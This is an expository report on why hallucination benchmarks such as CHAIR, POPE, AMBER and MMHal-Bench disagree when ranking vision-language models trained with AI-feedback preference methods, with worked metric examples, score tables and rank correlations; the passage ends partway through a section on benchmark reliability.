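# Why hallucination benchmarks disagree about vision-language models trained on AI feedback

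## What do the benchmarks measure, and what does training on AI feedback change?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text, such as a description of a photograph or an answer to a question about it. The output sometimes contains hallucinations, which are statements that the image contradicts or does not support. Grounding is the degree to which the output depends on, and agrees with, what the image shows.

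*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) collects typical mistakes of LLaVA, an open model that joins an image encoder to a language model. When asked whether the jam on a slice of bare toast was strawberry, LLaVA answered yes. This is an object error, because the answer adds something that isn't in the picture. LLaVA also called a fire hydrant's yellow cap red, which is an attribute error, and said that a yellow boat floating in front of a white yacht was behind it, which is a relation error. A list of the objects in each photograph would be enough to catch the first error but not the other two, because the hydrant, the boat and the yacht are all in the pictures.

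Since 2023 many research groups have tried to reduce these errors through further training. Sun and colleagues trained on human judgements, paying about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons between answers. Other groups replaced the human annotators with AI feedback, meaning preference labels, corrections or scores that a model produces. They report their gains on a handful of benchmarks, and the ranking of the trained models often changes from one benchmark to the next. Most of the controlled evidence concerns LLaVA and its successor LLaVA-1.5, both from 2023, so it may not apply to newer models.

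### How the training works

Preference optimization trains a model to favour the better of two responses. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, divides the training data into three parts: a prompt (an image with a text instruction), a chosen response and a rejected response. For the toast, the chosen response might be "The bread is bare" and the rejected one "The jam is strawberry". The base model is the model before this training.

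The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Earlier practice was to train a separate reward model on the pairs and then to use reinforcement learning to raise the score that the reward model gave. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed both steps and trained the model on the pairs directly. For one pair, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

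In this loss, *x* is the image and text prompt, *y⁺* is the chosen response and *y⁻* is the rejected one. The term *π_θ(y|x)* is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and *π_ref(y|x)* is the probability that a frozen copy of the base model assigns to it. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets the constant *β*, which scales the comparison with the base model. Training averages this loss over all pairs.

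At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable than it was under the base model, or the rejected response less probable. It can also fall while both lose probability, if the rejected one loses more. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these methods, describes a variant called mDPO that adds an anchor to stop the chosen response from losing probability.

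The loss rewards whatever separates chosen from rejected responses across the data. The image enters the formula only as part of *x*, and no term measures truth. If the chosen responses agree with their images more often, training moves the model towards agreement. If they are also shorter or mention fewer background objects, training moves the model towards those traits too. The effect of training therefore depends heavily on how developers make the pairs.

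One way to produce AI feedback is to have a stronger model rank answers. For the dataset VLFeedback, researchers collected answers from 12 vision-language models and had GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model from 2023, grade them and pick the best. They then trained a model called Silkie on the resulting 80,000 examples. Most of the answers come from models other than the one being trained. Amirloo and colleagues consider this a weakness of such data because the model learns from text it would not have written itself.

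POVID takes 17,000 answers from LLaVA's own instruction data, treats them as correct, and has GPT-4V insert mistakes such as a wrong attribute or relation. It generates more rejected responses by giving the model a noisy version of the image. HA-DPO instead starts with the model's own description of an image. GPT-4 checks the description for hallucinations, and a rewriting step puts the good and bad versions in the same style.

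RLAIF-V (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needs no proprietary model. The model in training answers the same prompt several times with different random seeds, so that the candidate answers share a style. A language model then splits each answer into single claims, for example that a clock reads around 11:20, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. An open vision-language model, the labeller, answers these questions. An answer loses one point for each claim where the labeller finds "no" more probable than "yes", and the higher-scoring answer of two becomes the chosen one. Human checkers agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 66.7% when the same labeller judged whole answers. RLAIF-V also drops pairs with a very short chosen answer, until the average difference in length is under one word.

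In the last family of methods, which includes SIMA and CSR, the model scores its own answers. The worry is that a model that mistakes a yellow cap for a red one will also approve the mistake when grading it. Yu and colleagues tested this with RLAIF-V by having one 12-billion-parameter model, OmniLMM, label the training data for itself. The share of its image descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, so self-scoring can still reduce errors, at least the plain object errors counted in that test.

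### What each benchmark counts

Hallucination benchmarks are either generative, scoring free text that the model writes, or discriminative, scoring its answers to closed questions, usually yes or no. The benchmarks below date from 2018 to 2023, and papers from 2026 still use some of the oldest. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports CHAIR, while *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) both use POPE.

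**CHAIR and Object HalBench.** CHAIR comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, who wrote it for the captioning systems of the time. It uses photographs from COCO, a public image collection with labels for 80 types of object. The model writes a caption. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and maps synonyms to the 80 types, so that "player" counts as "person". It also takes care that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The program then compares the result with the objects in the image, which it gathers from two places, the labels and a set of human captions. Both are necessary, because people call many things a "table" that the COCO labels leave out, and people's captions skip many objects that the labels include. Two ratios follow:

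$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{wrong objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a wrong object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Rohrbach and colleagues describe an image of a woman on the phone. One system's caption said she was sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. The caption names a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIRi is 1/3 and its CHAIRs is 1. Another system's caption said only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and it scored 0 on both.

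Later papers often compute CHAIRs per caption instead of per sentence. This made no difference when captions were one sentence long, but *Not Blind but Silenced* prompts models to describe the image in detail and allows up to 512 tokens (word pieces). A five-sentence description with one invented object scores 1 per caption and 0.2 per sentence, so two papers can report quite different numbers as CHAIRs.

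Both ratios look only at what the caption mentions, and an empty caption would have no errors at all. For this reason some papers add object recall. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports it as a check that a fall in hallucination does not come from leaving out content. Object F1 combines the two sides in one number. It is the harmonic mean of precision, which is 1 − CHAIRi, and recall:

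$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{annotated objects that the caption names}}{\text{all annotated objects}} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Object HalBench applies the same idea to long image descriptions. Its response-level rate is the share of descriptions with at least one wrong object, and its mention-level rate is the share of mentioned objects that are wrong. Neither rate measures recall. In the RLAIF-V experiments, Yu and colleagues used eight prompts to make the results more stable.

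**POPE.** *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposed this test, which uses yes-or-no questions instead of captions. For each image, the model answers six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. The original version has 500 COCO images and three sets of 3,000 questions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random set picks them by chance. The popular set uses the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole image collection. The adversarial set uses the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a fork when there is a plate. A later version adds two more image collections and has 27,000 questions in total, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination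 Detection* (2025).

The main score is F1, calculated from the model's yes-or-no answers and not from the objects in its captions. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the objects present to which the model says "yes". Li and colleagues describe the two measures loosely, but their reported numbers only fit this reading. They also report accuracy and the yes ratio, the share of all questions that a model answers with "yes". The yes ratio matters because a model can get a tolerable F1 without using the image. One early model, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial sets, so its recall was 100%, its precision 50% and its F1 66.7.

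*AMBER* has a caption part and a question part, both using the same 1,004 images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) took the images from an unlabelled portion of COCO and from a free photo site so that models would be unlikely to have trained on the annotations. Annotators marked 337 types of object, compared with 80 in COCO.

For the caption part the model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns and keeps those on the benchmark's object list, which removes words like "picture" and "side". Call the remaining objects *R*, the objects annotated in the image *A*, and a further list of absent objects that a model might easily imagine *H*. The four scores are:

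$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R|}$$

with Hal as the share of responses whose CHAIR is above zero. Cover is AMBER's name for object recall. The program works out CHAIR, Cover and Cog for each response and then averages them, so a caption with two objects weighs as much as one with ten. Because of the noun filter, an invented object that is not on the list goes uncounted. CHAIR's 80 types have the same effect, only more strongly.

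AMBER's question part has 4,924 questions about existence, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. The attribute questions cover state ("Is the … red in this image?"), number and action. The relation questions are all about whether two objects are in direct contact. AMBER tests attributes and relations only through direct questions. Wang and colleagues left them out of the caption part because they could not be sure a model's description would mention them.

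AMBER also reports precision, recall and F1 for its questions, but it treats "no" as the positive answer, whereas POPE treats "yes" as positive. Recall on AMBER is therefore the share of questions with the true answer "no" that the model answers "no". Accuracy still covers all questions. A model that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 66.7 on POPE and 0 on AMBER. An early model, mPLUG-Owl, answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on both tests, and its F1 was 68.1 on POPE's random set and 18.9 on AMBER. The questions differ as well, so the convention may not account for the whole gap, but a reader who doesn't know about it will misread a comparison of the two F1 scores. Wang and colleagues combine both parts of the benchmark in an AMBER Score, which is half of (1 − CHAIR + F1) and leaves out Cover.

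**MMHal-Bench.** Sun and colleagues wrote 96 open questions, one of each of eight types for each of 12 object topics. The types are attributes, objects that are not in the image, comparisons, counting, spatial relations, the surroundings, description of the whole image, and other questions, including reading text. The model answers in its own words, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's response) rates each answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4 that could not take images. It received the question, the model's answer, the names of the objects in the picture and a human-written answer. A rating of 3 means "not informative, no hallucination", and ratings from 4 to 6 mean increasingly informative answers without hallucination. The benchmark reports the mean rating and the share of answers that contain a hallucination.

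Sun and colleagues tested the judge on answers from two models and found that it agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The judge cannot see the picture, and whether it is good enough without it is discussed later in the report. Its instructions also allow a model to be vague. In one of their examples, a photograph shows a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, and an answer that says "an airport" but cannot name the place counts as free of hallucination. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score highly. They also chose questions that the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA would fail. That model had the lowest mean rating of the eleven in their results, 1.11, so using it as the baseline makes improvements look larger.

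The same training can also produce very different gains on different benchmarks. When Yu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with RLAIF-V, its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 63.5% to 32.3%, while its accuracy on AMBER's questions rose only from 73.5% to 76.8%. Human annotators found hallucinations in 67.1% of its answers to a mixture of Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench prompts before training, and in 44.5% after. The rate therefore fell by about four-fifths on Object HalBench but by about a third in the human evaluation. Object HalBench counts only common objects, whereas the annotators could mark any kind of error, which probably explains much of the difference.

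### Two captions of one image

Two scores can disagree even when they use the same captions and the same list of objects. For example, an image might have five annotated objects: a person, a dog, a bench, a bicycle and a backpack. Caption A correctly mentions the person, dog, bench and bicycle, but also mentions a car and an umbrella that are not there. Caption B mentions only the person and the dog.

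| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects named | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong objects | 2 | 0 |
| CHAIRi | 33% | 0% |
| Object recall | 80% | 40% |
| Object F1 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Caption B is better by CHAIRi, and caption A is better by object F1. Both metrics are reasonable, but they treat omissions differently. CHAIRi does not penalize them, while F1 weights recall and precision equally. How heavily to penalize omissions is a choice. F0.5, a common variant, gives more weight to precision than to recall. It scores A at 0.69 and B at 0.77, which puts B ahead again.

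Human preferences don't settle the matter either. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a captioning contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than detail, and a study of visually impaired users in which some preferred correctness and others coverage. A blind person who wants to know whether a bench is free would have reason to choose A, even though it mentions an umbrella that isn't there.

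The same difference appears in the training data. If a labeller counts wrong claims, as in RLAIF-V, and judges every object correctly, caption A scores −2 and caption B scores 0. Caption B becomes the chosen response, and DPO raises its probability relative to caption A's, unless the filter for short responses removes the pair first.

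## Do the benchmarks rank the same trained models differently?

Two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of captions in opposite orders. Checking whether this happens with whole models requires several models trained from the same base model and tested on the same benchmarks. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

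### Nine models trained from LLaVA-1.5

Lu and colleagues made the comparison to test their own training method, APASI. In each training pair, the chosen response is the model's own description of an image. To make the rejected response, the same model replaces some of its sentences with new ones about objects that the description doesn't mention but that often appear with the ones it does. The model writes the new sentences without seeing the image. Lu and colleagues trained three versions. APASI-Base used 23,000 pairs, APASI-Scaled used 130,000, and APASI-IACL went through three rounds of training with fewer inserted errors each time.

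The other six models are POVID, HA-DPO, RLAIF-V, CSR, SIMA and CLIP-DPO. CLIP-DPO takes its preferences from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The table gives their scores on four tests. Object-Hal is Lu and colleagues' name for a CHAIR-style test of image descriptions. Lower scores are better on the two caption tests, and higher scores are better on the two question tests.

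| Model | Object-Hal captions (CHAIRi) | AMBER captions (CHAIRi) | AMBER questions (F1) | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (base model) | 13.7 | 7.8 | 74.7 | 85.9 |
| POVID | 9.0 | 5.2 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| HA-DPO | – | 3.7 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 6.0 | 2.8 | 84.5 | 78.9 |
| CLIP-DPO | – | 7.2 | 80.5 | 85.8 |
| CSR | 7.5 | 4.4 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| SIMA | 13.0 | 6.6 | 86.9 | 85.8 |
| APASI-Base | 9.2 | 6.0 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
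| APASI-IACL | 7.2 | 5.7 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| APASI-Scaled | 5.1 | 3.5 | 86.7 | 85.0 |

RLAIF-V has the best score on AMBER's captions and the worst on POPE, where it is seven points below the base model. SIMA comes first on AMBER's questions and eighth of nine on AMBER's captions, even though both parts of AMBER use the same images.

Whether training appears to help at all also depends on the benchmark. All nine models beat the base model on both parts of AMBER, but only POVID and CSR beat it on POPE. Some of the POPE losses are tiny (CLIP-DPO and SIMA are 0.1 points below the base model), so training left POPE scores roughly unchanged for most of these models and made them much worse for one. These POPE scores are for the standard prompt. Lu and colleagues also tried asking for a description before the answer, which changes the results, as discussed later in the report.

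Spearman's rho measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The values below were calculated for this report from the scores in the table, not by Lu and colleagues.

The first step is to replace each score with a rank, where 1 is the best. Models with equal scores share the average of the places they occupy. CLIP-DPO and SIMA both have 85.8 on POPE, which puts them in third and fourth place, so each gets 3.5. The next step is to subtract one rank from the other and square the difference. For AMBER's captions and POPE this gives:

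| Model | Rank on AMBER captions | Rank on POPE | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 1 | 9 | −8 | 64 |
| APASI-Scaled | 2 | 6.5 | −4.5 | 20.25 |
| HA-DPO | 3 | 8 | −5 | 25 |
| CSR | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| POVID | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| APASI-IACL | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| APASI-Base | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| SIMA | 8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| CLIP-DPO | 9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 30.25 |

The squared differences add up to 182. With *n* = 9 models, the usual formula gives:

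$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 182}{9 \times 80} = -0.52$$

This formula is exact only when no two models tie, and POPE has two ties. The exact method is to take the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. The ranks in each column have a mean of 5. The squared distances from this mean add up to 60 for AMBER's captions and 59 for POPE, and the products of the paired distances add up to −31.5. So:

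$$\rho = \frac{-31.5}{\sqrt{60 \times 59}} = -0.53$$

Models that do better on AMBER's captions therefore tend to do worse on POPE. The same method gives 0.03 for AMBER's captions against AMBER's questions, and 0.41 for POPE against AMBER's questions. The two caption tests, Object-Hal and AMBER's captions, agree much better, with a rho of 0.86 across the seven models scored on both.

With only nine models, two unrelated rankings would produce a rho beyond 0.7 in either direction about one time in twenty, so −0.53, 0.03 and 0.41 could all be due to chance. The 0.86 between the caption tests is above the equivalent threshold for seven models, about 0.79. The nine models aren't independent either, because three are versions of APASI. They also differ in much more than the training method, such as the amount of training data, with HA-DPO trained on 6,000 pairs and CLIP-DPO on 750,000.

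A bigger problem is that the scores don't all seem to come from the same experiment. POVID's scores on POPE and two general benchmarks match the original POVID paper's scores, which Amirloo and colleagues reprint. Other papers also report different scores for some of these models. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives HA-DPO a CHAIR of 6.2 on AMBER's captions instead of 3.7, which would move it from third place to seventh.

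RLAIF-V's POPE score is even less certain. Lu and colleagues put its F1 at 78.9, far below the base model. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 88.1%, 3.2 points above its figure for the base model. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so that accuracy means an F1 of at least 86.5, which would put RLAIF-V among the top three on POPE instead of last. But this paper's POPE figures have a problem too. For one of its DPO models, it reports an accuracy of 87.6% and a precision of 79.8%. On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, that precision limits accuracy to 87.3%. It isn't clear which paper is right about RLAIF-V.

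The next table shows how much the correlation between AMBER's captions and POPE depends on these choices.

| Change to the data | Rho |
|---|---|
| No change | −0.53 |
| Keep only APASI-Scaled of the three APASI versions | −0.63 |
| Leave out RLAIF-V | −0.33 |
| HA-DPO's caption score is 6.2 | −0.24 |
| RLAIF-V's POPE F1 is 86.5 or higher | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Both of these score changes | 0.29 to 0.37 |

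The negative sign is unreliable because two disputed scores are enough to reverse it. In every version, though, the agreement is far below the 0.86 between the two caption tests, so a model's rank on AMBER's captions is a poor predictor of its rank on POPE.

### One base model, several sets of preference data

Amirloo and colleagues avoided mixing scores from different papers. They trained one base model, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT), with DPO on several public preference datasets and ran the same tests on each resulting model.

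Amirloo and colleagues used VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. RLHF-V has 5,700 examples in which human annotators corrected the mistakes in a model's response, and the corrected text became the chosen response. Because the sets differ so much in size, the team also repeated the training with a random 5,000 examples from each. The table shows the POPE score, the mean rating on MMHal-Bench (with the original judge, which doesn't see the image) and object recall in percent. Higher is better on all three.

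| Training data | POPE | MMHal-Bench | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86.40 | 2.95 | 68.13 |
| VLFeedback, all 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.96 | 66.67 |
| POVID, all 17,000 | 88.09 | 3.16 | 73.48 |
| RLHF-V, all 5,700 | 83.86 | 3.15 | 64.26 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.31 | 2.92 | 68.03 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 71.80 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.25 | 64.68 |

Training on the full VLFeedback set lowers the model's POPE score by 4.6 points and leaves its MMHal-Bench score unchanged. But it raises the score on LLaVABench-in-the-Wild, which tests how helpful free-form answers are, from 80.85 to 90.55, the highest score of the three. The drop on POPE depends on the amount of data, since a model trained on only 5,000 VLFeedback examples scores almost the same as the base model.

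The conflict is clearer with RLHF-V and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. With 5,000 examples, the RLHF-V model scores two points lower than the base model on POPE and has lower recall, meaning it names fewer of the objects in the image, yet it has the best MMHal-Bench rating of the three models. The POVID model has the best POPE score and the best recall but no gain on MMHal-Bench at this size. When Amirloo and colleagues gave the judge the image, the order of the three models on MMHal-Bench was the reverse of their order on POPE.

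A gap of about 0.1 on MMHal-Bench may mean nothing, because Amirloo and colleagues give the same base model 2.95 in one part of their study and 3.06 in another. The difference between VLFeedback and POVID at 5,000 examples is no larger than that, but the RLHF-V model's lead of about 0.3 is larger.

They then changed one ingredient of VLFeedback at a time, always with 5,000 examples. One version kept the chosen responses but had GPT-4 write the rejected ones by adding errors to them. This raised the MMHal-Bench rating from 2.92 to 3.39 and lowered POPE from 86.31 to 85.59. Another version did the same but took its prompts only from LLaVA's own instruction data, which the base model had already seen. It had the best POPE score, 87.63, and the worst MMHal-Bench rating, 2.85. Two more versions used chosen responses only from GPT-4V or only from LLaVA. Across all five training sets, rho between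 POPE and MMHal-Bench is −0.7 (again calculated here from the published scores). Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but the base model, training method and tests were the same for all five, so differences between papers can't explain the result.

The benchmarks also disagree about BDHS, Amirloo and colleagues' own method. BDHS makes rejected responses by hiding most of the image from the model while it writes, so that the model has to guess. With 5,000 POVID examples, it reached 88.75 on POPE and 75.58% recall, higher than any of the three public sets did. Its MMHal-Bench rating was 2.61, well below the untrained model's.

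The preference data may be part of the reason. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on each preference dataset and checked how often they scored the chosen response above the rejected one. Guessing would be right half the time. When the reward models started from LLaVA-1.5, the one trained on POVID was right for 99% of new POVID pairs but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs, and the one trained on RLHF-V was right for 12% of POVID pairs.

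These results are much worse than guessing, so the preferences in the two sets must be nearly opposite in some respect. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to recognise the original text. In POVID, the original text is the chosen response and the edited version is the rejected one, while RLHF-V reverses these roles. If they are right, DPO on the two sets could also push a model in different directions that have little to do with the image, and neither resulting model would be likely to be better at everything.

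### Newer base models

Zou and colleagues tested whether models newer than LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 behave the same way. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model from a different family, each on the same 8,000 examples with four methods: plain DPO, its variants mDPO and CHiP, and their own method, OPPO. OPPO adds a comparison between images. It trains the model to give a correct answer the highest probability when the relevant part of the image is magnified, a lower one when the image is unchanged, and the lowest when the image is noisy.

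The table shows results for two of the three base models. MMHal-Bench scores here are the share of answers that contain a hallucination, so lower is better in the last two columns.

| Model | POPE (accuracy) | MMHal-Bench (hallucination rate) | AMBER captions (CHAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.9 | 59.2 | 8.8 |
| + DPO | 87.6 | 65.8 | 6.5 |
| + mDPO | 87.8 | 65.2 | 4.4 |
| + CHiP | 88.1 | 56.2 | 2.9 |
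| + OPPO | 87.9 | 52.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.3 | 27.5 | 4.6 |
| + DPO | 86.8 | 27.0 | 4.4 |
| + mDPO | 86.6 | 27.2 | 4.5 |
| + CHiP | 86.5 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| + OPPO | 87.0 | 25.4 | 4.0 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the benchmarks still give conflicting results on whether training helped. Plain DPO improves the model's results on POPE and AMBER's captions but worsens its MMHal-Bench result by 6.6 points. Even within Zou and colleagues' CHAIR test, DPO cuts the share of object mentions that are wrong from 26.5% to 7.2% but raises the share of captions with a wrong object from 54.7% to 58.1%. On LLaVA-NeXT, plain DPO improves the captions but worsens the results on both POPE and MMHal-Bench.

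This kind of conflict disappears for Qwen2.5-VL. All four methods improve on the base model on all three tests, and OPPO is best in every column, including the nine that the table leaves out. The order of the other three methods still changes. CHiP is second on MMHal-Bench and on AMBER's captions, but last of the four on POPE. These gaps are very small, though. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so one answer changes the score by about one percentage point, and OPPO beats the base model by about two answers.

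The order of the four methods is also fairly stable on the LLaVA models. On LLaVA-NeXT, OPPO and CHiP take the first two places on POPE, MMHal-Bench and AMBER's captions, mDPO is third and DPO is last. The benchmarks agree much more here than in the experiments of Amirloo and colleagues. One difference is that Zou and colleagues changed the training formula and kept the data the same, whereas Amirloo and colleagues did the reverse. It seems likely that the benchmarks disagree most when the models learned from different data, although two studies with different base models aren't enough to confirm this.

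Han and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their method resembles RLAIF-V, except that the model being trained always checks its own descriptions. The trained model beat the base model on every benchmark they reported. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a wrong object fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 39.6% to 36.5%, and on AMBER's questions, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.7%.

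This result is hard to compare with Zou and colleagues' because the two papers report different scores for the untrained model. Zou and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 27.5% on MMHal-Bench, compared with 39.6% in the other paper, and a wrong object in 40.7% of the model's descriptions, compared with 15.1%. These gaps are several times larger than the gains from training in either paper. A model's score can apparently depend more on who ran the test than on whether the model was trained to avoid hallucinations, which is a good reason not to combine scores from different papers into one ranking.

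The evidence is thinner for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained four of them with RLAIF-V, OPA-DPO and their own method, RC-DPO. RC-DPO trains the model to assign the correct answer a higher probability after sound reasoning than after reasoning with its most image-dependent words removed. The table gives the share of responses on Object HalBench that mention at least one wrong object.

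| Base model | Before training | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.3 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

RC-DPO does best on all four base models, but the effect of the other two methods depends heavily on the base model. Both make R1-Onevision worse and OpenVLThinker better. So even on a single benchmark, a ranking of training methods on one base model may not hold for another.

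For reasoning models, evaluators must also choose whether to score the reasoning. Kong and colleagues scored the reasoning and the final answer separately and found more hallucinated objects in the reasoning. The score for the whole response was closer to the score for the reasoning. Two groups could therefore report very different hallucination rates for the same model if only one of them counts the reasoning.

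### Who wins depends on which tests a paper includes

A method that wins on every reported benchmark, like OPPO on Qwen2.5-VL, is weaker evidence that benchmarks can agree than it looks, because the people who develop a method also choose which tests to report and rarely publish a method that loses. The studies above report very different sets of tests. Han and colleagues don't report POPE for any model. Lu and colleagues report POPE and AMBER for LLaVA-1.5, and two of their three APASI models scored almost a point below the base model on POPE. For LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, they reported only the Object-Hal captions and two general benchmarks, and every score improved. Amirloo and colleagues left out CHAIR because they found that it didn't always follow the quality of the models. These choices can have good reasons and need not be attempts to hide bad results, but readers can't see a conflict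 between two tests when a paper includes only one of them.

Tuning can also make one method come first on every benchmark. Zou and colleagues varied two settings of OPPO on LLaVA-1.5 and reported the hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench, AMBER and their CHAIR test. The best combination has the same scores as the OPPO model in their main comparison. They ran the competing methods with the default settings from the original papers. OPPO may well be the better method, but it had an advantage on those three tests.

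Results disagree more on general benchmarks, which test abilities other than avoiding hallucinations. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), who used LLaVA-1.5 and the newer LLaVA-OneVision in *DA-DPO*, argue that plain DPO often reduces hallucinations but noticeably weakens general ability. They think this is because training concentrates on pairs where the difference between the two responses is obvious. In Amirloo and colleagues' experiments, all of the public preference sets lowered the score on MMVet, a general test of knowledge and visual reasoning, and the larger sets tended to lower it more. Lu and colleagues, however, found higher MMVet scores for all three APASI models. Their base model, LLaVA-1.5, started at 30.5 on this test and LLaVA-1.6 at 43.9, so the weaker model may have had more room to improve.

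Zou and colleagues added two tests of reading text in images, and the results conflicted sharply. All four training methods raised accuracy on TextHalu-Bench, from 64.9% to between 65.2% and 66.3%, but lowered it on KIE-HVQA, from 43.5% to between 27.8% and 31.6%. OPPO had the smallest drop, at 11.9 points. Zou and colleagues attribute part of the drop to KIE-HVQA's long and complicated prompts, which a small model may follow less well after this training even if its vision is no worse.

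## How consistent is each benchmark with itself and with human readers?

Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from inconsistency within each one. If a test gives a model a different score on a second run, or after a small change in wording, its ranking of models is unlikely to match another test's. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan and colleagues, 2024, revised in 2026) checks benchmarks for this inconsistency with methods that psychologists use on questionnaires.

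Yan and colleagues tested 20 checkpoints (released versions) of nine models from 2023, including LLaVA-1.5, on POPE, both parts of AMBER, MMHal-Bench, OpenCHAIR, GAVIE and HallusionBench. OpenCHAIR tests captions without CHAIR's limit of 80 object types. In GAVIE, a GPT model grades free-form answers out of 10. HallusionBench asks yes/no questions about images that are easy to misread, such as optical illusions.

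### Four checks from psychological testing

Reliability is the consistency of a test's results, and validity is how well the test measures what it is meant to measure. Yan and colleagues use two indicators of each. Three of them are correlations (Pearson's *r*) between two sets of scores for the same models:

$$r(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

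Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the two scores of model *i*, and the bars mark averages. Unlike Spearman's rho, *r* is calculated from the scores rather than their ranks.

| Indicator | Formula | What the second term stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | r(X, X′) | scores from a second run of the same test |
| Parallel-forms reliability | r(X, X*) | scores from a reworded version of the test |
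| Criterion validity | r(X, H) | scores from human readers of the responses |
| Content validity | error types tested / 8 | the eight types on Yan and colleagues' list |

The list is nearly the same as MMHal-Bench's question types, but it lists actions as a separate type. POPE, OpenCHAIR and AMBER's captions cover only the existence of objects. MMHal-Bench, HallusionBench and GAVIE cover all eight types, but MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and the other two don't label their questions by type. Yan and colleagues count three types in AMBER's questions. That seems strict, because AMBER's attribute questions include number and action, which would make five.

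### Running a benchmark twice

Scores from two runs of POPE correlate at 0.9996, and scores from two runs of MMHal-Bench correlate at 0.88. The gap is unsurprising, since POPE scores yes-or-no answers, while MMHal-Bench uses an LLM judge to rate free text.

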